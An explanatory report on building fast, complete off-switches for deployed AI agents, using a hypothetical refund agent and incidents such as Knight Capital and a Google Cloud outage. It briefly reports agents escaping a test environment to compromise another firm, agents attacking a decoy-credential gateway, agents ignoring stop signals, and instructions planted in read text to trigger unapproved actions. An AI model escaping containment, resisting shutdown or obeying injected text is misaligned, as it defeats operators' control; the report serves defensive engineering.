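# Off-switches for deployed AI systems: what an immediate, vendor-independent stop requires

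## What stopping a deployed AI system means

An off-switch for an AI system is the mechanism, along with the people and permissions around it, that an organisation uses to stop a running system from acting. Policy papers also call it a kill switch or an emergency shutdown. In *AI Kill Switches*, a short explainer for policymakers, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) take the idea from industrial safety, where refineries and chemical plants have standard equipment that halts a process when conditions become hazardous. Legislators now want the same for AI, and the EU's AI Act has a clause on a "stop" button. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that the image of a button is misleading, because several parties share control of an AI agent and halting one part can leave the rest running. He is right on that point because of how these systems are built.

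### From text to action

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle its refunds. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps using tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "pay a refund".

A customer writes to a retailer that a parcel arrived broken. The message joins a queue, a list of work waiting its turn. A program on the retailer's side, the orchestrator, takes the message off the queue and sends it, along with the order record and some standing instructions, to a hosted endpoint, a network address where another company runs the model. The model returns text that includes a request, in a fixed format, to use the refund tool for this order and amount. The orchestrator reads the request and calls the payment company's service, sending a credential, a key that lets software use the retailer's account. The payment company, a downstream service,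 then moves the money. The orchestrator reports the result to the model, which writes an email for the orchestrator to send.

When an AI agent makes a payment, the model outputs a line of text and ordinary software carries it out. Companies have known how to block, log and switch off this kind of software for decades. Some deployers route all of an agent's calls to outside services through one checkpoint, called a tool gateway, which gives them a single place to block those calls. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) uses older kill switches, such as emergency buttons and reactor shutdown rods, to make the general point that the ability to halt a process belongs to the environment in which it runs, and the process itself need not supply it.

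An agent is harder to stop than a chatbot, which produces no more output once it loses its model. An agent's work is spread across queues, access keys and other companies' computers, and some of it can continue for a while without the model.

### Who controls which part

The vendor is the company that supplies the model or the AI product. It controls the endpoint and the versions of the model behind it, and can change or withdraw either. The deployer, here the retailer, runs the system in its own business and controls the orchestrator, the queue and the payment key. A cloud host owns the machines that run the orchestrator (the vendor may rent from one too). The host can cut off a machine or a network connection, but usually doesn't know which program pays refunds. Affected outsiders are people and firms affected by the agent's actions, who may have no contract with anyone in the chain. They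 control only their own systems.

Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a kill switch its "intervention owner", and note that this need not be the technology's developer or owner. Kill switches also vary in how much they shut off. A network-level switch can block one address or sever the links between many, and a hardware-level switch can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

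Perez recounts two events from the summer of 2026 that show how the meaning of a stop depends on a party's position. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access to the public one returned only on July 1. A business that had built on that model lost it for almost three weeks, regardless of the state of its own system. In July about 700 OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An outsider that doesn't know whose agents are attacking it can block them from its own systems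 but can't switch them off.

The deployer sits between these two. It can't touch the model, but it holds most of what turns the model's text into actions.

### What counts as a stop

A stop is any act that makes all or part of a running AI system cease taking actions. Several other emergency measures resemble a stop, and some of them are good ideas, but they leave the system acting or able to act again.

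Suppose the agent pays 120 refunds a minute, 24 of them in one currency. A faulty update makes it overpay each of those 24 by $50, while the other 96 remain correct. The retailer loses $1,200 a minute, or $20 a second.

A throttle lowers the agent's rate. If the staff cut it to 12 refunds a minute and the mix of currencies stays the same, it overpays 2.4 customers a minute on average and loses $120 a minute. This gives the staff more time, but it makes nine in ten customers wait, most of whom would have received the right amount.

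A rollback restores an earlier version while the agent keeps acting. If the update alone caused the fault, this ends the overpayments with almost no disruption. But a rollback, unlike a stop, requires a diagnosis, and in the first minute nobody may know whether the fault lies in the retailer's own instructions, a table of exchange rates or a change the vendor made to the model. If the vendor's change is the cause, the retailer may not be able to restore the earlier version.

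An override replaces one output. A supervisor who corrects a wrong refund before it goes out saves $50, but the system still sends the other 23 that minute.

When a model refuses a request, it returns text declining it, and the orchestrator moves on to the next message, which the model may answer. In their benchmark, Lee and colleagues test whether a signal placed on a web page halts a misbehaving agent. They count runs in which the agent refused before it met the signal separately from runs in which it halted on meeting it. Halting on the signal proved unreliable too, because the signal was only text for the agent to read, and compliance varied considerably with the underlying model. A stop that works by cutting off the payment key doesn't depend in the same way on the agent's interruptibility, meaning whether it accepts being stopped.

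The remaining alternative, a pause, is the most similar to a stop and the most likely to be mistaken for one. A pause suspends work under some arrangement for resuming it. While it lasts, the refund agent pays nothing and the losses are zero, as they would be under a stop.

### Hard cases

Before anyone noticed the fault, the agent also emailed a customer and falsely told them that the retailer refunds postage on every order. No stop can recall that email. The definition covers only *further* actions, so the retailer has to deal with the false promise by other means, probably an apology and possibly the postage. The same goes for money already in a customer's account. But a stop must cover any action that a remaining step could still prevent. This includes a refund waiting in the queue, so if that refund goes out after the staff have pressed the switch, the stop was incomplete.

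If the vendor withdraws the model, as Anthropic did in June, the orchestrator's next call to the endpoint returns an error. Some orchestrators can be set to send the request to a second model when this happens, in which case the refunds continue. Without such a setting, the orchestrator can still carry out any refund requests it has already received, and the payment key still works for every program that holds a copy. New requests eventually stop arriving, but that is much weaker than stopping the system. The retailer needs to know whether anything can still spend its money, even though vendors and journalists will say that the AI is off.

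The paused agent is the hardest case. Staff suspend it at 14:05. At 14:20 a routine monitoring program finds the idle process, mistakes it for a crashed one and restarts it, and the agent resumes overpaying 24 customers a minute with nobody watching. During those fifteen minutes, no observer can tell the pause from a stop. The two differ in what can end them, and standards for industrial machinery include a precise rule about this.

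### The emergency stop in machine safety

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops on machines, the red mushroom-shaped buttons on a yellow background. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines the emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce hazards to people, the machine or the work in progress. It must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protections such as the release of trapped people. Once triggered, it stays in effect until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine. Restarting takes a separate, intentional, manual command, according to the trade magazine Control Design. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006) lists the manual reset requirement among the significant changes from the 1996 edition.

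By this rule, the agent that started running again at 14:20 was never stopped. An emergency stop for AI would be a single command that one person on duty could issue. It would override retries, schedules, fallback models and monitoring programs, and stay in force until a person lifted it. Lifting it would allow the agent to run again but would not start it.

Two more of ISO's requirements also apply well to AI systems. The person at the button must not have to weigh the consequences before pressing it, so someone must weigh them beforehand. The emergency stop must also supplement other safeguards, not replace them. In the retailer's case, a check in the payment software that no refund exceeds what the customer paid would have blocked every full refund that was $50 too high, without a switch or a person.

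How a machine stops is separate from what triggers the stop, and Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, a round-up of answers from equipment suppliers, calls confusing the two a common misconception. Another standard, IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, covers how a machine stops. IDEC's *Group Safety Standards IEC60204-1*, a summary by a manufacturer of safety switches, sets out the standard's three stop categories. The right-hand column lists analogous stops for the refund agent, which are not part of the standard.

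| Stop category | On a machine | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0, uncontrolled stop | Power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that produce motion) goes off at once, as when someone pulls the plug | The retailer revokes the payment key at once, whatever the agent is in the middle of |
| 1, controlled stop | The machine brakes under power, and the power goes off when it is at rest | The orchestrator takes no new messages, finishes and records the refunds in hand, then loses the key |
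| 2, controlled stop with power remaining | The machine comes to rest with the power still on, as in a normal production stop | The orchestrator finishes the refunds in hand and waits, with the key still valid |

In all three, the power in question is the power to the actuators. In the refund system, the closest equivalent to an actuator is the call that moves money, and the closest equivalent to its power supply is the key. Shutting down the model is more like switching off the machine's control computer, which may not stop the motors.

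An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. According to the Control Design round-up, category 2 does not qualify because the machine still has power and can restart without any further step. The paused agent was in the same state.

Of the other two categories, category 0, which cuts the power at once, is not always the safer. A heavy drum or flywheel that loses power may go on spinning dangerously for a long time, when a powered brake would have stopped it. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* adds that a sudden loss of power can throw a machine's internal mechanisms out of step with one another. The American standard NFPA 79 allowed only category 0 for emergency stops until a 2002 revision also allowed category 1.

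Both problems can also occur with the refund agent. Refunds that the payment company accepted before the retailer revoked the key may still go out, like the drum that keeps turning. And if the agent has paid a refund but not yet recorded it, the retailer's books won't match the payment company's, so a later retry could pay the customer twice. A category 1 stop avoids the second problem by finishing the refunds in hand, but some of those refunds may be wrong. If there are ten and one in five is wrong, finishing them adds two overpayments on average, or $100.

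The analogy has limits. A machine stands in one place and its operator can see whether it has stopped. Machine safety also has little trust in software here: one of the suppliers in the Control Design round-up writes that the standards rule out a touchscreen button as an emergency stop, though another can imagine a software version on specially built safety equipment. An AI off-switch will nearly always be software, at least in part. What it can borrow from the red button is the list of demands, to which the agent's scattered parts and hired model add some of their own:

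- The stop has to be fast, which at $20 a second means counting from the start of the fault to the last wrong refund.
- It has to be complete, reaching every queue, retry and copy of the key through which a refund could still go out.
- Its scope has to be adjustable, so that the retailer can halt the 24 faulty refunds a minute and keep paying the other 96.
- The retailer must be able to carry it out with no action by the vendor and no service that the vendor runs.
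- The halt has to leave the system in a safe state, one in which it does no further harm, until a person restarts it.
- Somebody on duty needs the authority to order the stop, and needs to know what evidence is enough.
- The agent itself should neither resist being stopped, nor avoid it, nor seek it.
- The retailer needs proof, from tests made before the emergency, that the switch works.

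## How fast an immediate stop has to be

The retailer loses $20 a second from when the faulty update goes live until the last wrong refund goes out. That interval is the stop latency. Writers on kill switches often measure a shorter one. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, an undated post on the personal software blog tianpan.co, starts the count only once somebody has decided to stop. Whoever maintains the switch needs that number, but it leaves out the time before anyone knows something is wrong, which can easily be the longest part of the stop latency.

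### Where the time goes

Five delays make up the stop latency:

- Detection lasts from the start of the fault until a person or a monitoring program notices it.
- Decision lasts from then until somebody, or an automatic rule, orders the stop.
- Transmission is the time the order takes to reach every program that must act on it.
- Taking effect is the time those programs then need before they start no more actions.
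- Completion is the time that actions already under way take to finish.

How quickly a fault is detected depends on how conspicuous it is. When a crash took down much of Google Cloud in June 2025, engineers were working on it within two minutes. In October 2026, a change to the company's storage service slowed customers' uploads and made some fail. Google Cloud says this fault began at 04:00 and was detected at 04:50, although engineers were actively monitoring the system. The refund fault is even harder to notice, because the agent goes on paying at its usual rate, nothing crashes, and customers who receive too much have little reason to complain.

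A decoy can expose a fault that would otherwise be hard to notice. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents attacked a gateway that contained a decoy credential. The gateway revoked an agent's access the first time the agent used the decoy. It caught three agents this way, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the decoy. Revocation was immediate, and the gateway denied the agents' 58 later requests, so nearly all of the delay was in detection. An automatic rule like this also reduces decision time to almost nothing, where a person might need minutes. But it makes mistakes. In another run, a legitimate agent that already held the correct key used the decoy anyway and lost its access.

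The delay before a stop takes effect is easy to overlook, because software can report a stop that hasn't happened yet. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks, the ready-made software from which developers build orchestrators. He cancelled a run while one of its tools was working and recorded whether the tool's action still took place. It did in at least one configuration of every framework. Typically, the tool was running on a separate thread, and the framework stopped waiting for that thread without interrupting it.

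Khan ran the same test on Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows, which delivers a cancellation only when the running task sends a heartbeat, a periodic sign that it is alive. A task without heartbeats carried out its action after the cancellation, but an otherwise identical task with heartbeats did not. On such an engine, the interval between heartbeats adds to the stop latency. Khan's probes are deliberately tiny programs, so they show that late actions can happen but not how often they happen in production.

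He also defines an action's commit point as the moment after which the tool can no longer revoke the action by itself. For a refund, that is roughly when the payment company accepts the request. After the commit point, a stop can no longer prevent the action and can only wait for it to complete.

### Harm as rate times latency

If a fault does harm at a constant rate, the total harm is that rate multiplied by the stop latency. At $1,200 a minute:

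| Stop latency | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 4 | $200 |
| 1 minute | 24 | $1,200 |
| 45 minutes | 1,080 | $54,000 |
| 24 hours | 34,560 | $1,728,000 |

When the rate varies, the retailer has to add up the loss minute by minute. The rate may rise in the evening, when more people shop, and a botched repair can also raise it.

The same product shows how much money shortening each delay would save. Suppose detection takes four minutes, decision two minutes, transmission 90 seconds, taking effect one second and completion three seconds. The stop latency is then 454 seconds and the loss is $9,080. Cutting transmission to one second would save $1,780, and halving the detection time would save $2,400. Detection and decision account for $7,200 of the loss, which improving the switch cannot reduce because it occurs before anyone uses the switch.

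### Why the command arrives late

Many companies would build the refund switch as a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off while it runs. Staff change the flag on a web page to stop the agent, but the change takes time to reach it. The website tianpan.co lists typical delays, without citing measurements: about 200 milliseconds to reach the flag service, one to three seconds to copy the change to other regions, 30 to 60 seconds in a cache, and up to 60 seconds until each server next fetches the flag, a regular check known as polling. A cache stores recent answers to spare the central database repeated requests, and it returns an old answer until that answer expires.

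Suppose the retailer's servers poll every 60 seconds through a cache that keeps answers for 30. The cache stores the value "on" at 14:04:59, and the staff switch the flag off one second later. The cache returns "on" until 14:05:29, so a server that polls at 14:05:28 receives the old value. It polls again at 14:06:28 and gets the new value, 88 seconds after the staff acted. In the worst case, the two delays add up to 90 seconds, or $1,800.

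If the timing is random and the cache is in constant use, the average wait is shorter, at 45 seconds, with 15 from the cache and 30 from the poll. The loss depends on this average because each server that stops early also stops making its share of the overpayments, so the retailer can expect to lose about $900 on this leg. The staff can't truthfully say that the agent has stopped until the slowest server stops.

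These settings suit the ordinary uses of feature flags, such as showing a new page design to some customers, where a minute's delay does no harm.

A stop command can take much longer to reach every region if it is released the same way as other changes. Companies with servers in several parts of the world often release changes to one region at a time, so that an error shows up before it reaches everybody. tianpan.co puts the delay at minutes to tens of minutes when staff can remove the agent only by releasing a new version of the software.

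### Polling, push and leases

A control service can push the stop command to servers over a connection that stays open, instead of waiting for them to poll. According to tianpan.co, this takes between milliseconds and a few seconds. TechTarget, a trade publication, also recommends push because polling can be considerably slower. However, a server that has lost its connection never receives the command, so the agent keeps paying refunds.

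With a lease, a server stops paying refunds even if no stop command reaches it. The control service gives each server permission to pay refunds for a short period, for example five seconds, and the server must keep renewing it. To stop the agent, staff end the renewals, and the permission expires within those five seconds. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases decades ago to keep cached copies of files consistent, and *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites their paper. *AI-Paging* (2026) uses leases to route traffic to AI services. When a lease expires, the network removes the rules that direct traffic to the service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar but slower method, limiting agents' lifespans so that those cut off from their orchestrator shut down automatically.

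With a lease, the retailer can calculate the longest time a stop can take once the staff have ordered it. In the worst case the control service renewed a server's lease an instant before they acted, so the server can go on starting refunds for one whole lease. If its clock runs slow, the lease lapses late by the amount of the clock error. Just before it lapses, the server can start one more refund, which takes as long as the longest single action. The last refund therefore ends no later than:

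lease length + longest single action + clock error

For a five-second lease and a three-second refund, the bound is eight seconds plus the clock error. If the retailer allows half a second for the error, the loss after the order is at most $170. With the polled flag, the worst case is 93 seconds, or $1,860, including the same three seconds to complete a refund.

This bound holds only if the server counts the five seconds from when it requested the renewal, since a slow reply would otherwise lengthen the lease. The server must also check the lease immediately before each refund, and three seconds must be the actual maximum. That last condition may be the hardest to meet, because in three of the frameworks that Khan tested, an action could still take place after the software had reported that its time limit was up.

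| Method | Longest time in which new refunds can start | If the connection to the control service fails |
|---|---|---|
| Polling every 60 seconds through a 30-second cache | 90 seconds | The server keeps the last value and the agent runs on |
| Push | Usually a few seconds at most, but no guarantee | The command doesn't arrive and the agent runs on |
| Five-second lease | 5 seconds plus clock error | The lease lapses and the agent halts |

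A lease reduces availability because it makes the system fail-closed, meaning that the agent halts when it loses contact with the off-switch. If the control service is down for a minute, refunds stop for at least 55 seconds and at least 110 customers wait, although the agent was working properly. With a two-minute lease that servers renew every 30 seconds, refunds would continue through the same outage, but a stop could take 123 seconds plus the clock error and cost about $2,460. The retailer has to weigh small, probable interruptions against a loss that may never happen. It can also combine the two methods by pushing a stop command and relying on a lease of moderate length to stop any servers that miss it.

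### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose automated router sent stock orders to trading venues. On 1 August 2012, the router bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest record is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In the days before, Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old trading function, and the eighth server still had that function. The function split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop once the large order was filled. Years earlier, however, Knight had moved the part that tracked how much had been filled, without testing the function again. The eighth server therefore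 never stopped sending small orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, which led to 4 million trades.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error in the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

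People saw the symptom early, but the trading continued. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes, though trading losses don't build up evenly. The refund agent with the same latency would lose $54,000 in total, roughly one 8,500th of Knight's loss, so a stopping time means little without the rate of loss.

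An automatic limit would have helped Knight more than a faster stop button. The account in which the position built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together. At the average pace they built up, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. One of Knight's trading groups already used automatic shutdown for certain strategies when losses grew too large. A federal rule also required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset thresholds, and Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule.

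Knight's router contained no AI, but it followed obsolete instructions exactly, at a speed no human could match. An AI agent with access to a payment account poses the same difficulty. The case is good evidence that detecting a fault and deciding what to do can take up most of an emergency, and that repairing a system while it runs can increase the rate of harm. It provides little evidence of how quickly a stop command can reach an AI agent, because the SEC gives no separate time for the final disconnection. A limit meant to catch highly abnormal volume like the router's also might not catch the refund fault, because the agent pays its usual number of refunds but gets a fifth of the amounts wrong.

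### Google Cloud, June 2025

On 29 May 2025, Google added code to Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to Google Cloud has permission and stays within its quota. The code came with what Google calls a "red button" for turning it off. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a policy with blank fields entered the system at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June. The policy spread to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed around the world.

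Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The red button was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes. Three quarters of that time came after the engineers had identified the cause and the remedy, whereas most of the time at Knight passed before anyone had identified them.

Even then, recovery had only begun. Google (2025), in a preliminary notice, put the end of the disruption for all regions but one at 12:48, two hours after the start. In the remaining region, in Iowa, so many parts of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database on which they depended. (Servers that all renew their leases after an outage could do the same.)

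Google doesn't explain why its red button took so long to prepare. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suggests that the engineers may have expected it to work faster than it did, or judged the change too minor to need more. He concludes that kill switches are necessary but can't replace the gradual exposure of new code. Casalboni (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch you actually need*, instead counts the outage as a case of code without a way to turn it off in seconds. He works for a company that sells feature flags, and his account leaves out the red button. Google makes a different claim for flags, which is that one would have exposed the error in staging, before the code could harm customers.

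The faulty policy spread worldwide in seconds, but the fix took 15 minutes. Google has since said that it will roll out such data gradually. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) asks what new problems this might cause, such as inconsistent data between regions. For an off-switch, one option is to send ordinary changes slowly and stop commands fast. That seems right for the refund agent, but a stop command sent by mistake could then halt every region in seconds.

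The outage also shows the drawback of failing closed. When Service Control crashed, Google Cloud rejected requests it could no longer check, and Google now plans to let such requests through. For AI agents, TechTarget instead advises locking or restricting an agent that loses contact with its off-switch. Both approaches can be right, because a quota check that fails open lets some customers use too much of a service for a while, whereas a refund agent without a working off-switch can give money away.

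No AI caused this outage, and the harm was lost service rather than accumulating wrong actions. Google's worldwide network is also so much larger than the retailer's handful of servers that its 15-minute rollout can't be used to estimate the retailer's. But the outage shows that half an hour can pass before a switch works, even when the switch exists and the right people know they need it. Detection can also fail along with the service, as it did for some customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud.

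### How fast is fast enough

TechTarget's requirement that a kill switch achieve results in "fractions of a second" is too strict as a general rule and, in some cases, too lenient. The retailer can calculate its own time limit by dividing the loss it is willing to accept by the rate of loss. If it can accept $500 per incident, it has 25 seconds for all five delays together. A 90-second flag is then too slow, and so is any switch that depends on a person noticing the fault, so the trigger also has to be automatic.

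Suppose an agent drafts internal reports, and its errors cost staff $20 an hour to correct. The same $500 allows 25 hours, so someone can turn it off the next morning. tianpan.co recommends choosing the cheapest switch that acts before the damage becomes serious, and notes that an agent that runs batch jobs overnight doesn't need the fastest kind. This is sensible advice, because instant switches cost money to build and can fail in their own ways.

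A retailer can also gain time by delaying refunds. In the example with a stop latency of 454 seconds, the loss was $9,080. If the retailer held every refund for ten minutes before sending it to the payment company, the stop would come before the first wrong refund left, and the loss would be zero, provided that the stop covered the refunds on hold. Customers would wait ten more minutes for their money, which few would notice.

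The calculation doesn't work when a single action does all the harm. An agent might delete the only copy of the customer records, or send a million dollars to the wrong account. If the action itself is the first evidence of the fault, detection starts after the commit point, and even a switch with no delay comes too late. Lee and colleagues define an AI kill switch as one that halts the task "before any harmful action completes". The refund agent's switch can't meet that standard if an overpayment triggers it. That hardly matters when each refund is $50, but the million-dollar payment has to be stopped before it completes.

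Such an action needs a control that acts beforehand, such as a limit on the amount or a person's approval. But Khan found that in all five agent frameworks that can pause a run for approval before an action, the pause held back only the branch that had requested it. Another action in the same step went ahead without waiting, so even an immediate rejection came too late to prevent it. When he had live models drive unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. His tasks made the problem likely, though, and in more natural customer-service tasks the models made their changes one at a time. He could still reliably cause it by planting instructions in the text that the agent read.

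## Where a stop must act so that nothing keeps running

A stop is complete if no action caused by the system occurs after the stop takes effect. For the retailer, this means no refund goes out on the agent's instructions, whichever program sends it and whichever key that program uses. A fast stop can be badly incomplete, because the main agent may halt within a second while another agent it set to work keeps issuing refunds for an hour.

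The definition is hard to apply because a stop rarely takes effect everywhere at once. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore separates two events. First, the deployer withdraws the system's authority at a single recorded moment. Each service through which the system can act then sets up a barrier and rejects anything that depends on the withdrawn authority from that point on. The stop is complete when every barrier is up and the deployer has accounted for each action that a service accepted before its barrier. The deployer needs a full list of these services, since the system can still act through any that are missing from it.

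Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an agent appears to have stopped, but an action it started still goes through. The agent has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. Staff cancel its task and get confirmation, revoke its token, and watch its process exit. A worker program on another machine then picks up the message and finalizes the reservation. In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, which used no real outside services, an already scheduled action went through in all three runs that relied only on cancelling the task or only on withdrawing authority. The action was stopped in both runs that added barriers at the services.

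### Six places to cut

Someone can cut off a refund at several points between the model and the customer's bank account. The speed of each cutoff depends on how the deployer has built the system.

| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What survives it | Who controls it | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | New text from the model | Refund requests already received, the queue, the keys, any fallback model | The vendor | From the next call to the model |
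| Orchestrator | New tasks, and the tool calls it would have made | Tools already running, sub-agents and jobs in other programs, the keys | The deployer | Seconds with push or a short lease, longer with a slow flag |
| Tool gateway | Every call that passes through it | Calls that go round it, actions past their commit point | The deployer | From the next call, once every gateway has the order |
| Credentials | Calls that need the withdrawn key or token | Self-contained tokens that haven't expired, other keys | Whoever issues them, often at the deployer's request | At once if the service looks up the key on every call, otherwise up to the token's lifetime |
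| Network | Traffic to the blocked addresses | Work that needs no blocked address, requests already sent | The deployer or the cloud host | Usually seconds on the deployer's own network |
| Compute | The programs on a machine | Queues, schedules, keys, copies on other machines | The deployer or the cloud host | Usually seconds, but the platform may restart the program |

The further a cut is from the payment, the more payments can still go through. Blocking the endpoint leaves everything between the model and the bank account running, while the gateway and the payment key come just before the money moves. The retailer should cut both, because the gateway can refuse a call even if its token is still valid, and revoking the key stops programs that never used the gateway.

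A gateway can stop only the tools that are routed through it. If a programmer forgets to route one, nobody may notice until an emergency. Khan built such a gateway, SoundGate, and added operating-system rules that let tools connect only to it. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach anything else. For payments, the retailer can get much the same protection by keeping the payment key only in the gateway, so that a program that bypasses the gateway cannot pay.

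Cutting off the network or the machines stops more, but Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader switches also cause more collateral damage. They also think that stopping an agent that has escaped its environment without the deployer's knowledge may require several broad switches together. The refund agent hasn't escaped its environment, so the retailer can start with the gateway and the key.

### What a stopped process leaves behind

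Ending a process ends one program on one machine. The agent may already have handed part of its work to sub-agents, which are separate agents that it started. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises a set of risk-management guidelines for treating shutdown as if it involved a single entity, noting that "[k]illing the parent does not recall the children." Messages in a queue also outlast the agent, since they stay in storage until a program retrieves them.

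Some work starts automatically after a stop. A scheduled job runs at its set hour whether or not the agent that created it still exists. Many programs automatically retry failed requests after a pause, and they may also retry requests that were refused during a stop. Cloud platforms can restart programs too. If the retailer has set its platform to keep four copies, or replicas, of the agent running, the platform replaces each copy that the staff shut down. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers the task.

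Copied credentials are harder to find, because a key produces no activity until something uses it. A sub-agent may hold its own copy of the payment key, or a new token that it obtained with that key. The agent may also have saved instructions or settings that other programs read. If the faulty update wrote a wrong exchange rate into a shared table, a separate program that uses the table could keep overpaying after every copy of the agent was gone.

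A stop can reach too far or not far enough. Suppose a translation agent works for both the refund agent and the delivery desk. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking agents' authority, points out that cutting off everything below the refund agent would also cut off the translator, although the delivery desk still authorises it. A rule that reaches only the retailer's own systems would miss sub-agents that run at other companies. Zhu and Wang would let the shared agent continue only after a fresh check that the remaining work has valid authority from elsewhere. That is the right standard for a system with the records to support it. A retailer without such records may do better to stop the translator as well and restore it a few minutes later, since a late translation does less harm than continued overpayment.

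### Why a revoked token can still work

Revoking a credential takes effect at once if the service looks up the credential on every call. When the payment company deletes the retailer's key from its list, the next request with that key fails. Many systems avoid the lookup by using self-contained tokens. The issuer writes the permission and an expiry time into the token and signs it. The service then checks the signature and the time without contacting the issuer. This saves a message on every call, but the issuer can't withdraw the token before it expires unless it tells the service separately.

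OAuth is the usual standard for giving software limited access to an account. A program presents an access token with each call and uses a refresh token to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009) defines how a program requests that the issuer revoke a token. It requires issuers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so a compliant issuer can leave access tokens valid until they expire.

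A server can report that it has revoked an access token when the token still works. According to AuthHero's *RFC 7009*, a documentation page for an open-source login server, the server answers a request to revoke an access token with a success code but doesn't look the token up. Its access tokens are self-contained, so it keeps no record of them. The documentation advises revoking the refresh token or the session and letting the access token expire. Suppose the refund agent pays with a ten-minute token issued at 14:04, and staff try to revoke it at 14:05. They see a success code, but the token works until 14:14. In those nine minutes, the agent can overpay 216 customers by a total of $10,800.

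Short token lifetimes limit the gap, because a stop can be late by at most one lifetime. As with a lease, the system also halts if it can't reach the issuer. The retailer could lose up to another $72,000 with a one-hour token, or $1,200 with a one-minute token. A security executive interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends such time-bound credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". A retailer that can accept only $500 in losses per incident would need tokens that last well under 25 seconds, and looking up the token on every call may then be simpler.

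The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) addresses the same gap by defining signed messages in which an issuer tells other services about a change, such as a revoked session. A gateway that receives such a message can refuse the token before it expires. But the message has to reach the gateway, and Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when it gets only most of the way.

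They set up eight gateways on cloud machines, with two receivers that each passed CAEP messages to four gateways. In the faulty condition, a network rule blocked one receiver from reaching its gateways. That receiver still accepted and stored the revocation and reported success, but its four gateways went on allowing calls. In every repetition, 112 of 225 calls took effect. The design assigned exactly 112 calls to those gateways, so this share isn't an estimate of how often the failure happens in practice. When the researchers removed the block and the message got through, no calls took effect.

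They also let a benchmark agent choose its own calls after the revocation. When some gateways had not yet received it, the agent made 344 further calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases. The gateways denied all 31 calls the agent attempted when the revocation had reached every one of them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that no amount of evidence about delivery can establish that a revocation is complete, because a working system and a broken one produce identical records up to the moment the receiver stores the message. They would call a revocation complete only after every gateway on the list has confirmed it and a separate check finds no forbidden effect during a set period. For the retailer, that check is the payment company's record of refunds, which doesn't depend on what the gateways report.

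Revoking tokens also does little if the agent can get new ones. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would let an incident-response tool revoke all of a user's tokens with one request and make the user log in again. But a program with a stored password can log in again in a fraction of a second. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current session, from removing its identity and all its entitlements. In an emergency, the retailer must at least stop issuing tokens to the agent, though it doesn't have to delete the agent's identity.

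### A shutdown in order

A coordinated shutdown halts the agent together with everything it has set in motion. It has five steps:

1. Block new work, so that no program takes on another task or obtains a new token.
2. Revoke access at the gateway and at the services behind it.
3. Cancel running and pending tasks, including those of sub-agents.
4. Disable schedules, automatic restarts and anything else that could start the work again.
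5. Check for remaining activity.

Lu's version, meant for environments where researchers test AI systems, includes the same steps but lists revoking access after cancelling tasks and disabling schedules. In a live payment system, revoking access early is better because cancelling tasks can take minutes and may fail, and every program that still has access can spend money in the meantime.

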